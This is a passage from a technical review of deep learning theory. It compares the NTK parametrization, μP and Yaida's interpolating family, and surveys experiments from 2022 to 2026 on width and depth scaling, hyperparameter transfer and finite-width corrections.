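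Roberts's argument has some force as a reason to study the NTK parametrization, but it is harder to defend as a reason to build systems with it. Strong coupling defeats one mathematical method, the truncated series, and Tensor Programs describe μP networks exactly, though they require a great deal of computation. A formula for a network's output is also not enough to establish whether the network is safe. Justifying the use of the NTK parametrization in real systems would require evidence that the formula helps people find or prevent dangerous behaviour, and Roberts offered none.

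### Yaida's bridge between the two scalings

In his first reply, Roberts had announced Yaida's paper, which connects the two scalings through a continuous family. Yaida requires that, before training, the signals in every hidden layer be of order 1 and every layer contribute equally to the NTK. These requirements don't fix the size of the output, so the initial variance of the output weights can be smaller than in the NTK parametrization by a factor of n^s. To keep the contributions equal, the last layer's own learning rate must also be smaller by n^s, and the overall learning rate must be larger by n^s for the output to change by an amount of order 1. The last layer then learns at the same rate as in the NTK parametrization, while the other layers learn n^s times faster. Setting s = 0 gives the NTK parametrization, and s = 1 gives μP.

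The amount of feature learning follows from counting powers of n^s. In the NTK parametrization, the ddNTKs have an effect of order L/n. Three learning rates multiply a ddNTK in the update of the output, which contributes n^(3s), while the smaller last layer contributes n^(−2s). The effect is therefore of order

γ = (L/n) n^(3s) n^(−2s) = L/n^(1−s).

The dNTK contains an odd number of output weights, so its average is zero, and it acts through its correlation with the output. The powers of n^s cancel in that correlation, so the effect is of order L/n for any s. Random fluctuations of the NTK between seeds are also of order L/n.

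Consider a network with n = 1,024 and L = 16, and suppose an engineer widens it to n = 4,096 while holding γ fixed:

| s | γ at n = 1,024, L = 16 | Depth needed at n = 4,096 | Fluctuations L/n, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (NTK parametrization) | 0.016 | 64 | 0.016 → 0.016 |
| ½ | 0.5 | 32 | 0.016 → 0.008 |
| 1 (μP) | 16 | 16 | 0.016 → 0.004 |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates without numerical coefficients, but they show a gap in the joint reply on LessWrong. A network with an aspect ratio of 0.016 is weakly coupled under the NTK parametrization but strongly coupled under μP. GPT-3's shape therefore doesn't establish that the first correction describes the model unless its scaling is also close to s = 0.

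The table also shows that under μP, widening the network at fixed depth reduces the fluctuations without losing any feature learning, which avoids the trade-off behind Roberts and Yaida's best aspect ratio. But γ equals the depth and can never be small, so the series cannot be truncated.

Yaida uses γ to sort the possible limits of very large networks into four:

- If s < 1 and only the width grows, γ goes to zero and the network ends up in the kernel regime.
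- If s = 0 and depth grows in proportion to width, γ = L/n stays fixed. The network learns features and still varies between seeds, and the series works when γ is small.
- If s = 1 and only the width grows, the result is the mean-field or μP limit, which learns features but is strongly coupled.
- If s lies between 0 and 1 and depth grows like n^(1−s), γ stays fixed while effects of order L/n vanish. Yaida calls this a "missing limit". It combines feature learning with vanishing fluctuations, and for small γ the series still works.

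After Yaida posted the paper, Yang pointed out to him that the family had already appeared as the "uniform parametrization" in an appendix to Yang and Hu's paper, with ρ = (1 − s)/2, and Yaida added a note to say so. But Yang and Hu had kept the depth fixed, and at fixed depth every member of the family except μP falls into the kernel regime. Yaida showed how depth must grow for the other members to keep learning features.

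Yaida's calculation covers multilayer perceptrons with smooth nonlinearities, and he worked out the terms beyond the ddNTKs only for networks with one hidden layer. The paper reports no experiments. He doubted that one value of s would be best for every problem, and noted that nobody had yet run fair, systematic comparisons across tasks, architectures and optimizers.

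## Testing the theories against real networks (2022–2026)

Since 2022, researchers have tested the theories in two ways. Some check whether trained networks behave like the infinite-width limit or the limit plus a correction. Others check a theory's practical rules, such as how to change the learning rate as a network widens. A theory can pass one test and fail the other, because a crude description of training may still yield a good learning rate.

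### Do wide networks behave like the μP limit?

If the μP limit describes real networks, widening a network beyond some point should hardly change what it learns. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They trained ResNet image classifiers on CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, and on about a million ImageNet photographs. They also trained transformer language models on Wikitext-103 and on C4, a collection of web text. In the main experiments the networks did not see the same data repeatedly, which rules out memorization as a cause of differences between widths.

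On CIFAR-5m, networks of width 128 followed nearly the same loss curve as the widest ones throughout training. ImageNet required a width of about 512 and Wikitext-103 about 4,000. All three widths are ordinary for practical networks.

Two networks can have the same loss and still make different mistakes, so Vyas and colleagues also compared outputs on individual test examples. Because an infinitely wide network can't be trained, they used their widest network as a proxy for the limit. As width grew, the score that a network gave to the correct answer approached that of the widest network. The hidden layers were also similar across widths. In the ResNets, the signals entering the last block's neurons had a Gaussian distribution before training and a clearly non-Gaussian one afterwards, and the trained distribution was almost identical across widths. In the kernel regime, training would not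 have changed the distribution. The transformers' attention matrices, which record how much each word draws on every other word, also converged.

Vyas and colleagues widened a four-layer convolutional network under both μP and the NTK parametrization, set up so that the two versions were identical at width 128. Wider networks trained slightly faster under μP, but under the NTK parametrization they trained more slowly and had higher test error. Atanasov and colleagues found the same pattern starting from width 64 and attributed it entirely to the parametrization.

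This experiment does not contradict Roberts, because depth stayed fixed while width grew. But it shows that losing feature learning hurts performance at practical widths, and that μP prevents this without extra layers.

### Finite width as a source of error

In Roberts's theory, finite width makes feature learning possible. Under μP, it instead makes the network deviate from a limit that usually performs better. Vyas and colleagues split this deviation into variance and bias. The variance depends on the random seed and shrinks like 1/n. Averaging the outputs of several networks trained from different seeds also reduces it, to about an eighth with eight networks. The bias is the gap that remains between a large ensemble of such networks and the infinite-width network.

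For narrow networks, the bias was much larger than the variance, especially on harder tasks. A single wide network therefore beat an ensemble of narrower ones. In these μP networks, most of the extra error from narrowness was common to all seeds, whereas Roberts and Yaida had treated variation between seeds as the main drawback of making a network deeper or narrower.

Vyas and colleagues traced the bias to the principal components of the NTK. The eigenvalues hardly changed with width, but the components did, and in narrower networks more of the target lay along components with small eigenvalues, which train slowly. They found this in a small network in the lazy regime and in the NTKs of the ResNets trained on CIFAR-5m.

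The agreement between widths weakened as training went on, so longer training required wider networks to match the limit. After substantial training on ImageNet and Wikitext-103, the loss followed the formula

loss = C n^(−β) + D,

where D is the loss at infinite width. A first-order correction to the μP limit predicts β = 1 for every task. The measured exponents differed from task to task and were far from 1, so Vyas and colleagues concluded that perturbation theory around this limit fails late in training. Roberts expands around the kernel limit instead, so the result does not refute his series directly. But at fixed depth his first correction also shrinks like 1/n, and it would need help from later terms to produce an exponent that depends on the task.

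Wider networks usually do better, but when the researchers trained repeatedly on 50,000 images, half of them with noisy labels, some ensembles of narrow networks beat ensembles of wider ones.

### Reusing the settings of small models

If training looks the same at every width, the best learning rate should also be the same. Yang, Hu and colleagues based a method on this idea in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). Engineers tune the learning rate and other hyperparameters on a narrow μP network, then reuse them on a wide one that would be too expensive to tune. In the paper's test on a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters, μP outperformed the standard parametrization, which is PyTorch's default. *Tensor Programs V* presents μP as the only scaling that allows this transfer across widths.

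In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), Everett, Xiao and colleagues disputed both the comparison and the claim of uniqueness. At Google DeepMind, they trained tens of thousands of transformers under four parametrizations, with widths from 128 to 16,384 and up to 26.8 billion parameters. They gave each parametrization its own rule for how each kind of layer's learning rate should change with width. They also tuned a constant multiplier for each kind of layer at width 1,024 and reused it at the other widths.

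With these rules, hyperparameters transferred under every parametrization. The best base learning rate varied with width as n^(−0.05) for the standard parametrization, n^(−0.02) for the NTK parametrization and n^(−0.06) for μP, which is almost no variation. These are the test losses of the largest models, trained with Adam (lower is better):

| Parametrization | One learning rate for all layers | Per-layer rates, tuned constants |
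|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.625 | 2.572 |
| NTK | 2.592 | 2.591 |
| μP | 2.727 | 2.599 |
| Mean-field | 2.638 | 2.633 |

According to Everett and colleagues, *Tensor Programs V* had compared μP with per-layer learning rates and tuned constants against the standard parametrization with neither. In their table, that comparison favors μP, with a loss of 2.599 against 2.625. When both have per-layer learning rates and tuned constants, the standard parametrization wins by 0.027. That gap corresponds to a good deal of computation, since a standard model with 15.3 billion parameters beat the μP model with 26.8 billion. It is still smaller than the gap between μP and the mean-field parametrization, which are equivalent in exact arithmetic. Everett and colleagues traced the mean-field model's poor performance to rounding in Adam, so numerical details can matter as much as the choice between theories.

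The success of the NTK parametrization here doesn't support the kernel regime, because Everett and colleagues use the name only for the initial weights and the factors that multiply them, and choose the learning rates separately. They argue that with suitable rates, such a network can learn features at infinite width, although Yang and Hu's theorem seems to rule this out.

The disagreement comes down to one assumption. Under the NTK parametrization, a change Δaᵢ in the activations of the last hidden layer changes the output by

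(1/√n) Σᵢ vᵢ Δaᵢ,

where the vᵢ are the initial output weights. Suppose each Δaᵢ is of order 1. If its sign is unrelated to that of vᵢ, the sum is of order √n and the output changes by an amount of order 1, which is harmless. If the signs tend to agree, the sum is of order n and the output changes by about √n, which blows up. Yang and Hu assume agreement, so the features have to freeze to keep the output finite. Everett and colleagues assume there is little, so the features can move.

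Agreement is present after one step in a network with one hidden layer, where gradient descent moves each activation in proportion to vᵢ. It is less clear how much of it persists as a large transformer trains. Everett and colleagues measured alignment on a scale where ½ means none and 1 means complete alignment. In the output layer it peaked above 0.9 under μP and between 0.7 and 0.8 under the standard and NTK parametrizations, and it varied greatly during training. But this measure combines the trained weights with the trained activations and does not isolate the sum above. The researchers also acknowledged that they could have missed slow growth in the outputs, which might destabilize still wider models. Their results show that the rules work up to a width of 16,384, which is enough for many large models, but they do not show that the infinite-width limit learns features.

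### Growing depth as well as width

All of Everett and colleagues' models had eight transformer blocks, so their ratio of depth to width fell from about 0.06 to 0.0005 as width increased. Training still worked well at the largest width, which is hard to reconcile with a general requirement that depth grow with width. Roberts's requirement applies to the NTK parametrization with its original learning rates. Outside that setting, the more pressing problem is how to add layers without retuning the network.

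In a transformer, the usual approach is to shrink what each block adds to the signal as the number of layers L grows:

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + L^(−α) F_ℓ(h_ℓ),

where h_ℓ is the signal entering block ℓ and F_ℓ is what the block computes. Before training, the blocks' contributions are random and independent. L of them add up to about √L times the size of one, so α must be at least ½ to keep the total bounded. In 2023, Yang, Yu, Zhu and Hayou proposed α = ½, a scaling known as Depth-μP. Blake Bordelon, Boris Hanin and others arrived at the same scaling independently and found that the best learning rate stayed nearly constant as both width and depth increased. Yang and his co-authors were more pessimistic. They argued that true transfer across depth was impossible for any α, though ½ worked best in practice.

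Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, with Hanin again among the authors, found that α = 1 does allow it. They call this scaling CompleteP. A block with just two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows why α matters:

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + L^(−α) w₂ w₁ h_ℓ.

For the final signal to change by an amount of order 1, each of the L blocks should contribute about 1/L, which requires each weight to move by about L^(α−1). The terms with one weight change are then of order L^(−α) × L^(α−1) = 1/L, and the term with both changes, Δw₂Δw₁, is of order L^(−α) × L^(2α−2) = L^(α−2). The term with both changes is therefore smaller by a factor of L^(α−1), which stays constant as layers are added only if α = 1. With α = ½, the factor is 0.1 at 100 layers and goes to zero as more are added. Each block then behaves as a linear function of its own weights, a form of lazy training caused by depth.

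In tests on models with 2 to 128 layers, the best learning rate and initial weight size stayed the same across depths only for α = 1. Dey and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the word embeddings. Compared with μP, CompleteP saved 11.8% of the computation at the best shape, which had 32 layers, and 34.4% in a model with 179 layers. The version with α = ½ did worse than μP at both depths.

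These runs also provide evidence about the best shape, the question that Roberts and Yaida had approached through mutual information:

| Parameters (without embeddings) | Best width | Best depth | L/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 512 | 16 | 0.031 |
| 300 million | 1,024 | 24 | 0.023 |
| 1.5 billion | 1,984 | 32 | 0.016 |

The best depth doubled while the width nearly quadrupled, whereas Roberts and Yaida's formula gives a fixed best depth-to-width ratio for a given nonlinearity and number of outputs. This is weak evidence against the formula, because three model sizes are too few to establish a law and the formula describes untrained perceptrons under another parametrization. The best ratios do fall in the range that Roberts and Yaida had noticed in successful networks. The optimum is also broad. At the largest size, CompleteP models stayed within 1% of the best loss up to a ratio of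 about 0.085, while μP models did so only up to about 0.026. Part of the apparent penalty for deep, narrow networks therefore came from poor tuning.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, explained why earlier work had reached different values of α. They required each block's contribution to be of order 1/L, both for its initial weights and for every combination of weight changes. If a block contains one weight matrix, there is no product of two changes to preserve, and α = ½ is allowed. If it contains two or more, as transformer blocks do, α must be 1. They took width and depth to infinity without fixing the ratio between them, so feature learning does not require the two to grow in proportion.

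Zheng and colleagues derived the condition for linear networks after one training step, then tested it on GPT-2-style language models. Under their parametrization, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant as width and depth grew. However, the best learning rate also transferred reasonably well across moderate depths under the standard parametrization. They attributed this to normalization layers, which rescale the signals and so hide its instability. When they removed the LayerNorm layers, the standard parametrization became unstable, while theirs continued to work with as many as 256 layers.

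### The finite-width programme after the book

In *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization* (2023), Dinan, Yaida and Zhang applied the book's methods to transformers. They calculated how signals and gradients pass through a wide, untrained transformer, and from this derived how initial weights and learning rates should depend on width. They left out the finite-width corrections, which were not needed for these scaling rules and would have made the text four times as long. The paper therefore does not include the part of the book's theory that describes feature learning.

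Dinan and colleagues tried four scalings on an image-classifying transformer with 86 million parameters, tuning the learning rate and weight decay separately for each. The hybrid with s = ½, halfway between the NTK parametrization and μP in Yaida's family, performed best, and μP performed worst. This gives some support to Yaida's doubt that either extreme is always right. But all four networks had a width of 768, so the experiment could not show how each scaling behaves as networks grow. They also found that the NTK scaling's advantage over the standard one came mostly from a learning rate about a thousand times higher for the parameters that encode position in the image. Their results for language models were more mixed.

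Work on the corrections themselves has continued with simpler networks. In *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) replaced much of the book's lengthy algebra with diagrams from particle physics. The lines in a diagram stand for signals and for fluctuations of the NTK, and fixed rules turn each diagram into a term in the formula. To find a correction of a given order in 1/n, one draws every diagram allowed at that order and adds up the terms. Dyer and Gur-Ari had used diagrams to find how such terms scale with width, but the new rules also give the terms' values and cover the dNTK and ddNTKs.

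Guillen and colleagues compared the first-order correction with averages over 100,000 or more random networks that used the smooth nonlinearity GELU, and found a good match down to a width of about 20. One of these comparisons was at the fourth layer, where that width gives a depth-to-width ratio of about 0.2, so the first correction can be accurate for networks that are far from infinitely wide. They also proved that for ReLU, the average NTK needs correction for two different inputs, but not at any order for an input with itself.

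This is the kind of published numerical check that the book left out, but it covers only perceptrons before training. A match at initialization doesn't test the formulas that distinguish Roberts's theory, which describe how the dNTK and ddNTKs change the network during training.

### A scaling law without feature learning

Roberts himself also worked on a model with no feature learning at all. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, set out to explain why the test loss of language models falls so predictably with size. For a model with N parameters and T training examples, experiments had found roughly

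loss = [(N₀/N)^(a/b) + T₀/T]^b,

where N₀, T₀, a and b are fitted constants. With unlimited data, the loss falls as N^(−a). With limited data, it levels off at a value set by T, and adding parameters stops helping.

The three physicists reproduced this behaviour with linear regression on fixed, random nonlinear features, so training adjusts only the features' weights. The power law comes from the data. If the independent directions in the data are ranked from largest variance to smallest, and the k-th variance is proportional to k^(−1−a), then the variances after the first N add up to an amount proportional to N^(−a). A model with N features that captures the first N directions misses this remaining variance. The nonlinear features extend this pattern beyond the number of directions in the raw input. Once N or T exceeds the number of hidden variables that generate the data, the power law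 breaks down and the loss stops improving.

A model with fixed features can also produce a smooth scaling law, so such a law is not evidence that a network learns features. The exponent in this model depends on the data. Vyas and colleagues also measured exponents that depended on the data, but in networks whose features changed.

In Maloney and colleagues' model, which uses fixed features, it is best to increase parameters and training examples in equal proportion. They warned that this may not hold for networks that learn representations, and they did not claim that fixed features fully explain language models. They ended by outlining how the methods in Roberts and Yaida's book could add representation learning to the model.
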